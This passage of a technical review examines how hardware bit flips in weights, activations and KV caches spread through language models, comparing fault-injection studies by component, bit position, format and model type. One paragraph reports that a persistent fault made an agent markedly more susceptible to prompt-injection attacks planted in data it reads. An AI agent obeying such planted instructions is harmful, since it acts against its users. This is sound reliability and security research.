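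A "masked" fault may still erase a token's content. Suppose the correct output was 0.5 in BF16, so that the flip made it about $1.7 \times 10^{38}$. With a down-projection weight of 0.01 and a gate value near 1, the token's row in the residual stream would hold numbers around $10^{36}$. Their squares overflow, and the normalisation returns a row of zeros, which would not stand out on a heat map. The token's keys and values would be zero in all later blocks, so later tokens could read it only through the blocks before the fault. In a long prompt, losing one token this way may not affect the output, unless it is the last token, which produces the next word. If a weight fault did the same to every row, the later blocks would receive no information from the prompt.

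Two faults are too few to show how often faults behave this way. An 8-billion-weight model in a 16-bit format has about 128 billion weight bits, and the trace follows a fault in one of them. The heat maps cover only the first 50 rows and 50 columns of tables that have thousands of columns, and a colour scale that highlights extreme values can hide an error of ordinary size.

### Infinities and NaNs inside attention

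In *ATTNChecker*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2025) ran a similar trace for attention, using four older models (BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and GPT-Neo). In each run, they set one entry in the result of one matrix product to infinity, NaN or a near-infinite value (a finite number so large that further arithmetic may overflow), then examined the matrices that followed. They repeated this for about 5,000 entries of each matrix, a tenth of the total.

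The four models behaved alike, and the extent of the damage depended on where the fault struck, not on which extreme value it left. In the table below, a row of the score matrix holds one token's scores for all the tokens it attends to, and a column holds every token's score for one token. The table's last column covers only near-infinite errors and gives the range, across the four models, of how often they made the training loss NaN, after which training cannot continue.

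| Fault hits | Scores | Attention weights | Averaged values | Attention output | Loss became NaN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query | one row | one row | one row | one row | 10–54% |
| Key | one column | whole matrix | whole matrix | whole matrix | 14–50% |
| Value | none | none | one column | whole matrix | 1–6% |
| Score | one entry | one row | one row | one row | 0.2–11% |
| Averaged value | none | none | one entry | one row | 0.4–10% |

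A wrong key enters every token's score for the corrupted token, which makes one bad column. Softmax works along rows, and each row now contains one bad score, so the damage fills the matrix. A wrong query affects only its own token's scores and stays in that row. A wrong value bypasses softmax. It corrupts the same coordinate in every token's average, and the output projection then mixes that coordinate into all the others. (In GPT-2 and GPT-Neo a token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so the "whole matrix" is the part from the faulty token onwards.)

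The errors also changed type as they spread. An infinite query coordinate multiplies key coordinates of both signs, so the scores became a mixture of plus and minus infinity, and softmax turned the whole row into NaN. Near-infinite queries and keys also became NaN, probably because their products overflowed. Near-infinite values, which never pass through softmax, became a mixture of near-infinite, infinite and NaN entries.

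Whether software can repair corrupted values depends on the pattern they form. Liang and colleagues keep two checksums for each row or column they protect, a plain sum and a sum weighted by position. If one entry is wrong, the discrepancy in the plain sum gives the size of the error, and the ratio of the two discrepancies gives the entry's position. For infinities and NaNs the ratio is meaningless, so the method searches for the bad entry and rebuilds it from the remaining values.

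Column checksums can also repair a whole wrong row, because each column then contains only one wrong entry. Row checksums repair a wrong column in the same way. When the whole matrix is wrong, every row and column contains many errors, and Liang and colleagues do not try to correct it. Their method can therefore repair a key error in the scores but not after softmax, and a value error in the averages but not after the output projection. They placed checks just before those two steps and a third on the attention output, and the method corrected every error they injected.

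The number of wrong entries does not reliably predict harm. A near-infinite error in the value matrix spreads to the whole attention output, but it made the loss NaN in at most about 6% of cases. A near-infinite error in the query matrix stays in one row, but it made the loss NaN in up to 54% of cases. An actual infinity or NaN in the value matrix made training fail every time. The errors that did not make the loss NaN were not necessarily harmless, since a loss can be finite and still badly wrong.

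Some faults disappeared completely. A NaN in the scores made the loss NaN in every BERT and RoBERTa run but in only 54.7% of GPT-2 and GPT-Neo runs. The likely reason is the causal mask, which discards each token's scores for later tokens. These make up nearly half of the score matrix, so a fault in one of them has no effect.

### The size of the error from block to block

The extreme values in these traces are easy to follow because they are far larger than the other values. Faults in 8-bit weights cause smaller changes, so researchers have to measure how far the activations move. Karamat, Saif and Chamon (*BitFlipScope*, 2025) flipped one bit at a time in an 8-bit version of Llama 3.2 3B, using a search method to find bits that do serious damage. They compared the hidden state after each block with the fault-free one by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and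 0 when they are perpendicular.

| Faulty block | Faulty projection | Similarity of the projection's output | Similarity after the block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | down | 0.59 | 0.84 |
| 9 | down | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| 12 | up | 0.38 | 0.81 |

If the error is perpendicular to the correct vector, a similarity of $c$ means that the error is $\sqrt{1/c^2-1}$ times as long as that vector. Under this assumption, the error in the down projection's output in blocks 5 and 9 was about 1.4 to 1.5 times as long as the correct output. After each block added that output to the residual stream, the error was only about 0.6 times as long as the correct hidden state, which is the dilution expected from the arithmetic.

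The faulty block also deviated more from the fault-free run than any other block, so the later blocks did not amplify the relative error. A flip of this kind still cut accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, from 61% to 3.2%, and from 69% to 3.9% in the larger Llama 3.1 8B. Both scores are far below chance, so the damaged models had probably stopped giving usable answers.

An error 0.6 times as long as the stream shrinks the other coordinates by a factor of only about 1.2 at the next normalisation. Crowding-out begins when an error is as long as the whole vector, so it does not seem to explain this collapse. A moderate change of direction may be enough when it happens to every token. Alternatively, large differences between tokens may not show up in the similarity scores, since the error from a wrong weight scales with each token's activation, and Liu and Chen traced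 their single points of failure to one outlier channel. Karamat and colleagues chose their bits for the damage they cause, so the figures apply to damaging flips, not typical ones.

*TrainSDC* traces errors through two small models by corrupting 100,000 elements of one module's output at once, flipping four bits in each. It measures relative error as the length of the difference between faulty and clean activations, divided by the length of the clean ones. Softmax and the residual addition strongly reduced errors in queries and keys. Errors in values, attention outputs and feed-forward outputs reached the residual stream with abnormal magnitudes because they are not normalised before the addition.

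One of the two models, NanoChat-GPT, normalises queries and keys after projecting them. This extra normalisation absorbs errors from the projections, but not errors that enter after it. Softmax also reduces an error only while the scores are finite, as the NaNs reported by Liang and colleagues show.

Studies of deliberate perturbations give fuller curves, though their disturbances are not hardware faults. *Chaos in reason* (2026) shifted one token's starting vector slightly and measured the difference at every layer. The difference grew rapidly in the first few layers, stayed level through the middle of the network and shrank in the last layers. In the middle layers, its size was almost exactly proportional to the size of the initial shift (the fitted exponent was 0.993), as the linear recursion predicts. This proportionality broke down for the smallest shifts because FP16 rounding set a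 minimum size for the difference.

*Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) reports a decline in error instead of a plateau. The researchers added to the residual stream a steering vector, which is meant to push the model's output a certain way. Over the following layers, the cosine similarity to the clean run returned towards 1, and the part of the error along this vector decayed exponentially.

Dilution leaves the absolute size of the error unchanged, so it could explain the first result but not the second. If the error along that direction shrank, later blocks must have written something that opposed it. This is direct evidence that blocks can cancel part of an error. Whether they do so for a bit flip is less clear, because a steering vector probably lies along a direction the model already uses, while the error from a fault can point in any direction.

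The two curves do not necessarily conflict, because one shows a disturbance that enters at the input and is amplified by early layers, while the other shows a disturbance that starts inside the residual stream, measured along one direction. Huang and colleagues also argue that early and middle blocks correct errors, but they infer this from the final accuracy after faults in different blocks. They did not inspect the activations, so their result fits dilution as well as it fits cancellation.

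### Why normalisation both contains and spreads damage

Sun and colleagues traced an error that normalisation masked, but Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found in *ReaLM* that normalisation can also spread an error. They introduced a single error into the hidden states just before normalisation, and the other elements changed dramatically because a large error skews the mean and standard deviation that normalisation uses. They say this is why the output and down projections, whose results go on to a normalisation layer, were the most sensitive components in their tests.

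Much of the disagreement arises because Sun and colleagues studied how errors spread between tokens, while Xie and colleagues studied how they spread between the coordinates of a vector. Normalisation cannot carry an error from one token's row to another, but if one coordinate is oversized, normalisation changes all the others in its row.

The damage to the row depends on the length of the error relative to the token's vector, as in the RMSNorm arithmetic. After normalisation, a check that looks only for extreme values would miss a very large error, even though the token's information had been lost.

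A similar effect occurs in fault-free models. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) shows that a few tokens in Llama2-7B and Phi-2 have activations so large that normalisation pushes their ordinary coordinates towards zero. In the example it traces, the normalised vectors of two different tokens became extremely similar. Healthy models can therefore work when the vectors of a few tokens contain almost no information specific to those tokens, which may help explain why a fault that wipes out one token in the middle of a prompt is often harmless. However, the model has adapted to its own massive activations during training, but a fault can create one at any token.

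An error in the output or down projection enters the residual stream directly, whereas a wrong query or key affects the stream only by changing how attention averages the values. Each block normalises only a copy of the stream, so an error that seems to vanish at one normalisation is still in the stream for later blocks. A trace that stops at the first normalisation after the fault therefore cannot show that the model has recovered.

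## Large campaigns with one random fault per run

To measure how often a random fault matters, researchers inject one fault per run at a random place, repeat this many thousands of times and average the scores. Traces of single faults show only how an error travels.

Agarwal, Chan and Pattabiraman (2023), in *Resilience Assessment of Large Language Models under Transient Hardware Faults*, ran an early campaign on five models, including BERT, GPT-2 and T5, and concluded that language models are quite resilient. Their largest model had about 223 million parameters, and they used ten inputs per dataset. Two later campaigns tested models of roughly 4 to 9 billion parameters on many more questions. Sun and colleagues used about 4,800 GPU hours, and Huang and colleagues about 3,000.

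### The two designs

Sun and colleagues compared the effects of flipping one bit in an activation, two bits in an activation, and two bits in a weight. Each activation fault occurred while the model was generating one randomly chosen token, whereas each weight fault lasted for the whole answer. The main models were Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B from Alibaba and Falcon3-7B from the Technology Innovation Institute. For translation and summarisation, they added Llama2-7B and two models fine-tuned for those tasks.

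Five of their nine datasets are multiple choice: MMLU, ARC (school science), TruthfulQA, WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to) and HellaSwag (picking the likeliest end to a passage). The other four require the model to generate text: GSM8K (school maths problems), WMT16 (German to English translation), XLSum (summaries) and SQuAD v2 (questions about a passage). For the popular benchmarks, they used standard subsets of 100 questions. With 1,000 runs per question, each score under faults averages 100,000 runs, which sample the fault locations well but include few distinct questions.

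Huang and colleagues tested Phi-3.5-mini, DeepSeek-7B and Gemma-7B on 13 tasks, of which nine have fixed answer choices, two are maths and two are programming. In each trial, they flipped one bit of an FP16 activation or weight during prefill, the first-token step or a later decode step. This gave six settings for each model and task, and they ran every question ten times in each. Extra runs on Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B gave similar results.

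The two campaigns also handle multiple-choice questions differently. Sun and colleagues take the option the model scores highest as its answer, while Huang and colleagues have the model write its answer and use a script to extract it.

### The average damage

Both groups found small average losses. Sun and colleagues report an average relative drop of 2.28%. Their worst case was 13.09%, for Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K with faults in weights. Huang and colleagues report drops of up to 4.25 on multiple-choice reasoning and 5.01 on generative tasks.

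The second pair of maxima are in percentage points and average three models each, which makes them look much milder. The 5.01 comes from HumanEval and is a relative drop of 11.8%. The worst case for a single model was Gemma-7B on the same task, which fell 5.31 points, from 32.22% to 26.91%. That is a relative drop of 16.5%, larger than the worst case of Sun and colleagues.

Huang and colleagues published accuracies that allow a fairer comparison. The table converts their three-model averages to a relative drop for each task and weights all tasks and all six fault settings equally.

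| Average relative drop | Sun and colleagues | Huang and colleagues (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 2.28% | 2.2% |
| Multiple choice | 1.65% | 1.1% |
| Generative | 3.2% | 4.8% |

The close match in the top row is partly luck. Two of the three fault types in Sun and colleagues' campaign flip two bits, which raises the campaign's average. Huang and colleagues include faults in late decode steps, which hardly affect multiple-choice answers and so lower their average.

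Low starting scores also inflate the relative drops on generative tasks. On MATH500, a set of harder maths problems, the three models averaged only 23.33% without faults, so an average loss of about 1.5 points is a relative drop of 6.6%. But on two multilingual tests, the models did so poorly that faults had little accuracy to remove. Huang and colleagues warn that a resilience result means little when the fault-free model is close to guessing.

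### Why generative tasks lose more

Sun and colleagues attribute the gap between task types to how a model produces its answer. In multiple choice, a fault may shift the options' scores without changing which one is highest, whereas in a written answer, one wrong token becomes part of the input for every later token.

Yang gives an example in *Characterizing and Enhancing the Resilience of Generative Large Language Models*, a talk on the same campaign. Samantha is 31, Raymond is six years older, and he had a son at 23, so the son was born 14 years ago. The fault-free model computed Raymond's age as 31 + 6 = 37. With a fault, the model wrote 31 − 6 = 25 instead. The remaining steps were sound, but the wrong age led to an answer of 2.

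Guessing adds to the gap between maths and multiple choice. A fault that wrecks the model takes a maths score to about zero, but on four-way multiple choice a wrecked model can still get a quarter of the answers right by guessing. If it started at 80%, it loses 69% of its score. On two-way questions such as WinoGrande, it loses about 38%. The same number of wrecked runs therefore produces a smaller average drop on multiple choice, even if errors spread in the same way.

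Weight faults caused nearly all the accuracy loss on GSM8K. They lowered accuracy by 13.09% for Qwen2.5-7B and 9.36% for Falcon3-7B, while the average drop across all three fault types was only about 3.85%. If that is a plain average over both models, activation faults lowered accuracy by about 0.2%. The number of flipped bits does not explain the difference, because weight faults and one of the activation settings both flipped two bits. A weight fault affects every token in the prompt and the answer, while an activation fault starts at one token.

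### Subtly wrong and distorted answers

Sun and colleagues sorted the wrong GSM8K answers into two kinds. A subtly wrong answer reads normally but contains a mistake. In a problem about the weight of a bag of sweets, the model copied 25 chocolate bars as 5 and calculated 1,800 grams instead of 2,600. A distorted answer consists of repeated or meaningless tokens. In another run of the same problem, the model wrote only exclamation marks.

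Weight faults distorted 13.28% of answers, compared with 0.89–1.21% for activation faults. These rates are probably for Qwen2.5-7B, because activation faults distorted fewer than 0.1% of Falcon3-7B's answers. Subtly wrong answers outnumbered distorted ones in most settings, but not for Qwen2.5-7B with weight faults.

The count of subtly wrong answers probably overstates the effect of faults, because it includes mistakes the model makes without any fault. Distorted answers, such as those filled with exclamation marks, are better evidence because a fault-free model rarely produces them. Other symptoms are harder to classify. Huang and colleagues saw DeepSeek-7B sometimes switch from English to Chinese under faults, which accuracy alone would not show.

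A cleaner way to measure subtle harm is to start from correct answers and count how many become wrong. Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026) did this with Qwen3-8B in *From Token Changes to Task Failures*. They flipped the highest mantissa bit or the sign bit of one BF16 number in the KV cache, at 30 random positions, and these flips never made the text incoherent. The table gives the results for the mantissa bit, and those for the sign bit were nearly the same.

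| Task | Correct answers whose text changed | Correct answers that became wrong | Share of changes that did harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP+ (programming) | 13% | 0.29% | 2.3% |
| MMLU-Pro (harder multiple choice) | 64% | 3.8% | 6.0% |
| TriviaQA (short factual answers) | 0.53% | 0.31% | 59% |

Most changes on the first two tasks did no harm, because a program or a line of reasoning can be worded differently and still reach the right result. A trivia answer is only a few words long, so changing it usually produces a different answer.

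Most harmful flips occurred on questions where the model was already unreliable. Yamamoto and Matsuura sampled 16 answers to each question without any fault and called a question fragile if at least one answer was wrong. Fragile questions made up 11% of the TriviaQA runs and accounted for every harmful flip in that dataset. They made up half of the MMLU-Pro runs and accounted for 627 of the 659 harmful flips.

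Some answers go wrong even without a fault, because processing the same question in a different batch changes the rounding slightly. On MMLU-Pro, rebatching made 1.5% of answers wrong, compared with 3.8% for a bit flip. On the programming task, rebatching changed the text of 11% of answers, almost as many as a bit flip did, but made none of them wrong. A small bit flip in the cache therefore behaves much like ordinary numerical noise, with a somewhat higher error rate.

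### Bit position

Based on the arithmetic, flipping the top exponent bit (bit 14 in 16-bit formats, numbered from 0 to 15) should do far more damage than flipping any other bit, and both campaigns confirm this. When Sun and colleagues grouped the wrong answers by the highest bit flipped, bit 14 accounted for the most answers of both kinds. Flips confined to the mantissa never produced a distorted answer.

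Huang and colleagues flipped one chosen bit at a time in FP16 activations during prefill. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage, Phi-3.5-mini scored 84.00% without faults and 62.79% when the flip hit bit 14. They report a range of 80.46% to 92.89% for all other positions. The upper figure can't be right, because it would mean that some flips raised accuracy by almost nine points. It is probably a misprint, so only the lower figure is useful for judging how much flips in the other bits can reduce accuracy.

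The same ranking appears in experiments with other models and fault sites:

- *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026) covers all 16 positions of BF16 numbers in the KV cache of Qwen3-8B, with 150 trials per position. At every position except bit 14, the text stayed close to the fault-free version. Its average score on ROUGE-L, a measure of shared wording that runs from 0 to 1, never fell below 0.71.
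- *From Bit-Position Sensitivity to Unequal Error Protection for DNN Inference Memory* (2026) reports paired tests, which compare a model's result on each input with and without the flip. The faults struck the outputs of matrix products in BERT and in a vision transformer, in FP16, BF16 and FP32. Only flips in exponent and sign bits had a statistically significant effect.

Image classifiers without attention showed the same dependence on bit position in the second set of experiments. This dependence therefore seems to come from the number format, and the transformer architecture matters more for where the error spreads next.

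### Number format

Sun and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-7B in several formats on four datasets. FP16 lost the least accuracy among the floating-point formats and BF16 the most. They also compressed the model's weights to 8-bit and 4-bit integers with GPTQ, a common quantisation method, and flipped two bits in one weight per run. Both integer versions kept nearly 100% of their fault-free accuracy, while the BF16 version lost noticeably more. Huang and colleagues found the same order, with quantised integers recovering best, followed by FP16, FP32 and BF16.

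The order follows from how much the worst bit flip can change a value. The change is relatively small in integers, a factor of 65,536 in FP16, and a factor of about $10^{38}$ in BF16.

FP32 has the same eight exponent bits as BF16, so the worst flip is equally large, but a single random flip hits the top exponent bit one time in 32 rather than one in 16. This advantage holds only if each run has one fault. An FP32 model has twice as many bits, so if every stored bit is equally likely to fail, it has twice as many faults and loses the advantage. Under the same assumption, quantised models look even better, since a 4-bit model has a quarter as many bits as a 16-bit one.

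Quantised weights can contain dangerous bits even when the average is close to 100%. Liu and Chen found single flips that ruined an 8-bit model, but a random campaign would seldom hit one. The GPTQ test also covered only weight faults. A quantised model usually still computes many of its activations in floating point, where a flip in the top exponent bit is as dangerous as it was before quantisation.

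### Model family and size

In the campaign of Sun and colleagues, the average relative drop varied among models with nearly the same architecture, from 2.08% for Qwen2.5-7B and 1.92% for Llama 3.1 8B to 1% for Falcon3-7B. They suggest that Falcon3-7B does better because its weights are spread over a wider range, so a flipped weight stands out less. They base this on a comparison of one layer, the last down projection. Flipping the top exponent bit multiplies every weight below 2 in magnitude by the same factor, so it's not obvious why a wider spread would protect a model from the most harmful flips.

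The summarisation model, a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, degraded less under weight faults than the original model. Sun and colleagues think that training on one kind of output may help a model stay fluent, but they did not test this separately.

They compared five sizes of Qwen2.5 (1.5, 3, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters) on four multiple-choice datasets and found no clear trend. Elsewhere in the paper they write that larger models are increasingly vulnerable to memory faults, but their size experiment does not support this. Agarwal and colleagues, however, saw the rate of corrupted outputs rise with model size on a task where the model fills in missing words. In *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026) name model size, architecture and task difficulty among the main determinants of vulnerability.

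The studies measure different effects of a fault. Chai and colleagues treat any token that differs from the fault-free text as a corruption, and Agarwal and colleagues relied partly on exact word matching. Sun and colleagues count a change only if the final choice is wrong. A larger model could easily change its wording more often without giving more wrong answers. Chai and colleagues also inject faults into the registers of individual GPU instructions, which can crash the program as well as corrupt a number. Their largest model has 3.2 billion parameters, and neither they nor Agarwal and colleagues tested models above the bottom of the size range where Sun and colleagues found no trend.

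Injecting one fault per run also fails to account for larger models being exposed to more faults. Qwen2.5-32B has about 21 times as many weights as Qwen2.5-1.5B, so its memory holds about 21 times as many bits that can flip. Even if a fault is equally likely to make either model fail, the larger one will fail more often in practice.

### Mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model replaces the feed-forward half of a block with several parallel networks, called experts. A small layer called the router sends each token to a few of them. A fault in one expert directly reaches only some tokens, so these models should be more robust.

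Sun and colleagues found that whether a mixture-of-experts model tolerates faults better than an ordinary (dense) model depends on the task. They compared Llama-3.2-3B with a model that combines eight experts of that size and sends each token to two. The mixture lost less accuracy than the dense model on translation and SQuAD v2, but slightly more on MMLU and ARC.

Their explanation is based on how many forward passes a task needs. Multiple choice takes one pass over the whole prompt, in which about a quarter of the tokens go through the faulty expert. Attention then spreads the error to other tokens, and later routers may send those tokens to the wrong experts. A generative task takes many more passes, each for a single new token, and most of those tokens do not go through the faulty expert.

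Huang and colleagues compared Phi-3.5-mini, a dense model, with Phi-3.5-MoE, a mixture-of-experts model with 41.9 billion parameters, on ARC and BoolQ. The two were about equally robust to activation faults. The mixture was more robust to weight faults, even though both tasks are multiple choice. With the fault present from prefill, the mixture lost 0.66 points on ARC and 1.50 on BoolQ, while the dense model lost 1.38 and 2.33. They attribute this to faults in experts that a question never activates, which have no effect.

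The two groups therefore disagree only about weight faults in multiple choice, where they got opposite results on ARC. They injected different faults. Huang and colleagues flipped one bit in FP16, so the top exponent bit changed in one run out of 16, and the weight was wrong by a factor of at most 65,536. Sun and colleagues flipped two bits, which doubles the chance of hitting that bit. If their model was in BF16, the baseline format in their quantisation test, the errors would be far larger, and damage to a quarter of the prompt may then be enough to ruin an answer. The models also differ. Microsoft built Phi-3.5-MoE as a mixture of experts, while the other is a merged model that an individual developer published on Hugging Face. Neither group ran the other's fault on its own model, so the cause of the disagreement is unknown.

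Both groups found routers sensitive to faults. When Sun and colleagues injected weight faults only into routers during translation, 78.6% of the faults changed which experts the model used. Of those runs, 47.4% produced at least one different token, and translation quality fell by about 2%. Huang and colleagues point out that routers hold less than 0.1% of the parameters, so a random fault rarely lands there.

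### Chain of thought and beam search

Sun and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B and Falcon3-7B on GSM8K with chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before its answer, and with an instruction to output only the final number. The models were more robust to both activation and weight faults with chain-of-thought prompting. Activation faults during the reasoning left accuracy almost unchanged, and weight faults reduced it to roughly 90% of the fault-free score.

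This is compatible with the finding that maths tasks, which involve long reasoning, lose the most accuracy, because the two results involve different comparisons. A long answer gives an error more chances to spread than a multiple-choice question does, but it also gives the model a chance to detect or bypass a wrong step before it gives its final number. When the model writes only the number, it has no later chance to correct a digit changed by a fault.

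Part of the measured benefit of reasoning comes from the experiment's design. In the reasoning condition, activation faults struck only the reasoning tokens, whereas without reasoning they could strike only the answer. The experiment therefore shows that faults in reasoning steps are often harmless, but it does not show what happens when a fault hits the answer after the reasoning. The scores are also relative to each condition's own fault-free accuracy. Models normally do worse on GSM8K without reasoning, so the same loss in points would look larger in that condition.

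Beam search, an alternative to greedy decoding, keeps several candidate texts at once, ranks them by total probability and outputs the highest-ranked one. If a fault puts a strange token in one candidate, that candidate's probability usually falls in later steps, and another can overtake it.

Sun and colleagues tried six candidates on translation and summarisation with two-bit activation faults. The two fine-tuned models lost significantly less than under greedy decoding. The general models also tended to lose less, but the difference was within the margin of error. Two candidates gave almost all the benefit, and adding more mostly increased the running time. They did not test weight faults, because those affect every candidate at every step.

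### What the averages hide

The small average losses seem to come mostly from a few runs that fail badly. In the main campaign of Huang and colleagues, activation faults during prefill lowered Phi-3.5-mini's BoolQ score by 1.29 points. In their test of single bit positions, flipping bit 14 lowered it by 21.21 points. If one run in 16 flips that bit, those runs add 1.33 points to the average loss, so the other 15 positions must have had almost no net effect. This comparison is approximate because the two tests may have sampled different places in the model.

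The test with two flips in one weight fits the same explanation. Across all 13 tasks, Phi-3.5-mini averaged 65.5% without faults, 63.97% with one flip and 61.92% with two. The loss grew from about 1.6 to 3.6 points, slightly more than double. Two random flips in a 16-bit number have a one in eight chance of including the top exponent bit, twice the chance with one flip. That accounts for most of the increase without any special interaction between the two flips.

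The same one-in-eight chance (12.5%) is close to the 13.28% of GSM8K answers that weight faults distorted in the campaign of Sun and colleagues. If those answers came from Qwen2.5-7B, as seems likely, nearly every weight fault that hit the top exponent bit distorted the answer. The model's overall loss of accuracy is consistent with this. If all the distorted answers were wrong and the model did as well as usual in all other runs, its accuracy would have fallen by 13.28%, close to the measured drop of 13.09%.

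Flips of this bit do not always ruin the output. Two-bit activation faults hit it as often as the weight faults did, and one-bit activation faults hit it half as often, yet activation faults distorted only about 1% of answers. Even the 62.79% accuracy on BoolQ is an average over runs, consistent with either about a quarter of them giving no usable answer or about 60% of them falling to random guessing.

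Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, tested agents, models that carry out tasks by calling software tools. They flipped two random bits of one weight for the whole of each run and measured output length as well as accuracy. On HomeBench, a set of commands for a smart home, Qwen3.6-27B's accuracy fell from 75.6% to 71.4%, but its average output grew by 51%, from 1,656 to 2,505 tokens.

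A few runs caused nearly all of that growth. Across three benchmarks, faults increased total output by 38%, and 96% of the extra tokens came from runs in which the model repeated a single token until it reached its limit. On AgentDojo, a test of agents that use tools such as email and banking, this happened in 11.3% of the faulty runs of Qwen3.6-27B, and none of those runs completed the task. The rates for the other two models were 1.3% and 4.8%. Agents sometimes recovered from lesser errors. After an invalid tool call, they finished the task in 3.3% to 25.9% of cases, depending on the model, for example by noticing that nothing had changed and trying again.

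Averages can also hide individual faults that make a model easier to attack without reducing its accuracy. AgentDojo includes attacks that plant malicious instructions in the data an agent reads. Random faults barely changed the average success rate of these attacks on Qwen3.6-27B, from 32.7% to 32.5%. Rubey and colleagues then took one fault that had let an attack through and kept it in place for the whole benchmark. Attack success rose from 31% to 43%, while the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed rose slightly, from 56% to 58%. On the tasks that simulate Slack, attack success rose from 57% to 92%.

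## How the damage depends on component, layer and moment

In the random campaigns, most of the damage came from flips of the top exponent bit, but many flips of that bit in activations did no visible harm. The outcome also depends on which matrix product contains the error, which layer it is in, and when the fault occurs during generation of the answer. Researchers mostly agree about the effect of the component but disagree about the effect of the layer. Comparing their experiments resolves an apparent contradiction in the results on the first answer token.

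### Which matrix product goes wrong

In the *ReaLM* study, Xie and colleagues compared the components of two Meta models, OPT-1.3B and LLaMA-2-7B. They were concerned with accelerator chips that save energy by running at low voltage, at which some circuits no longer finish a calculation in time. These chips multiply 8-bit activations by 8-bit weights and add thousands of the products in a 32-bit integer. The researchers flipped bits in those sums.

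Low precision limits the size of errors in stored 8-bit weights, but it offers little protection against bit flips in the 32-bit sums. The product of two 8-bit values is at most 128 × 128 = 16,384, so a sum of 4,096 products cannot exceed about 67 million. Flipping the second-highest bit of the sum changes it by about 1.07 billion, 16 times the largest possible correct value.

In OPT, the output projection and the second feed-forward matrix product were far more sensitive to faults than the query, key and value projections. (OPT's feed-forward half has two matrices and no gate, so the second serves as the down projection.) Xie and colleagues attribute the difference to the normalisation that follows the two more sensitive products.

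Huang and colleagues also found the down projection the least resilient. They flipped bits in the outputs of the last block's components while the model computed its first answer token on BoolQ. The gate and up projections were the most resilient, and the normalisation and the query, key and value projections were in between.

| Model | Fault-free accuracy | Fault in the last block's down projection | Loss in points |
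|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 84.00% | 76.78% | 7.2 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 82.13% | 72.13% | 10.0 |
| Gemma-7B | 85.01% | 74.58% | 10.4 |

They explain this differently from Xie and colleagues. They think the up and gate projections, which expand a vector, spread an error over more numbers and average it out, while the down projection, which compresses the vector again, concentrates the error.

This explanation does not fit how the faults were injected. The tool puts an error into the down projection's output after the reduction from 8,192 numbers to 3,072, so the reduction can't concentrate that error. Errors in the output of the gate or up projection do go through the reduction at the next step, but they did the least harm. If reduction amplified errors, they should have done more harm than errors in the down projection's output.

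The output projection is also a problem for the theory. In Phi-3.5-mini it maps 3,072 numbers to 3,072, so it can't spread or concentrate an error by changing the dimension. Yet Xie and colleagues found it among the most sensitive components. Huang and colleagues' own protection scheme covers matrix products that keep the dimension as well as those that reduce it.

The normalisation theory fits better but is incomplete. An error from any component passes through a normalisation after it reaches the residual stream, so normalisation alone cannot explain why query and key errors do less harm. The components also differ in how their errors reach the stream. Errors in the output and down projections enter it directly at full size. A wrong query or key first goes through softmax, which limits how far it can distort the average of the values. A wrong number from the up projection is multiplied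 by a gate value that may be close to zero. If the gate's output has a large negative error, the nonlinear function turns it into zero, and the model loses one of 8,192 features.

Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *FT2*, arrived at a similar rule by experiment. They call a layer critical if no scaling operation or nonlinear function comes between it and the next linear layer. In GPT-J-6B, they left one type of linear layer unprotected at a time and clipped the outputs of all the others to a normal range. They then injected single faults across all the linear layers and counted wrong answers on SQuAD v2. Between 0.29% and 0.38% of runs gave a wrong answer with the query, key or first feed-forward layer unprotected, compared with 0.75% to 1.82% with the value projection, output projection or last feed-forward layer unprotected.

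The rule makes the value projection critical, whereas Xie and colleagues found it resilient:

| Fault in | What the error meets before the residual stream | Xie and colleagues | Sun, Zhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query or key | Softmax, then the output projection | Resilient | Not critical |
| Value | Attention weights, then the output projection | Resilient | Critical |
| Output projection | Nothing | Sensitive | Critical |
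| Down projection or its equivalent | Nothing | Sensitive | Critical |

The number format may explain the disagreement. In FP16, an oversized value reaches the output projection in proportion to its attention weight, with no upper limit. An 8-bit model has to convert the inputs of the next matrix product back to 8 bits, and if it uses a fixed range, it cuts a huge value down to the top of that range. Oversized results from the output and down projections would keep their full size, because they enter the residual stream before any such conversion.

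The protection in the *FT2* experiment also affects its ranking of layers. In a fault-free run of OPT-6.7B, many outputs of the query, key and first feed-forward layers had magnitudes between 1 and 2, where flipping the top exponent bit gives NaN. The outputs of the value, output and last feed-forward layers mostly lay between −1 and 1, where the same flip gives a huge finite number. Sun, Zhu and colleagues consider NaNs the lesser problem because their method replaces each one with 0 and the residual connection supplies the rest of the information. Without that repair, a single NaN spreads to every later token. The test therefore shows which layers still need their own check when the others have one. An unprotected model might give a different ranking.

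None of these comparisons includes the output head, the final matrix product that computes the logits. Chai and colleagues included it in 5,000 single-fault runs on each of six small models. For each component, they measured how often a wrong output changed the generated text. The output head had the highest share in every model, above 18% in Qwen3-0.6B. Attention and the feed-forward half were at roughly 3% to 6%, and normalisation generally stayed below 2%. No later step can dilute an error in a logit, so the token changes if the error lifts a wrong word to the top or pushes the right one out of first place.

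### A few large errors or many small ones

Xie and colleagues also varied the number and size of the errors. The resilient components survived a few large errors or many small ones, but failed with a moderate number of medium-sized ones. The sensitive components failed with only a few large errors.

A simple model reproduces the failure in the middle of the range. It assumes that the errors in the attention scores add up to a fixed total of 10,000 and that each error hits a different token. An error of 10 is enough to make a token attend to the wrong context, and a larger error does no more harm because softmax is already saturated. Below 10, the harm is assumed to be proportional to the square of the error's size, as it is when small errors of random sign mostly cancel out.

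| Number of errors | Size of each | Harm per error | Total harm, in ruined tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 1 | 10 |
| 100 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1 | 1,000 |
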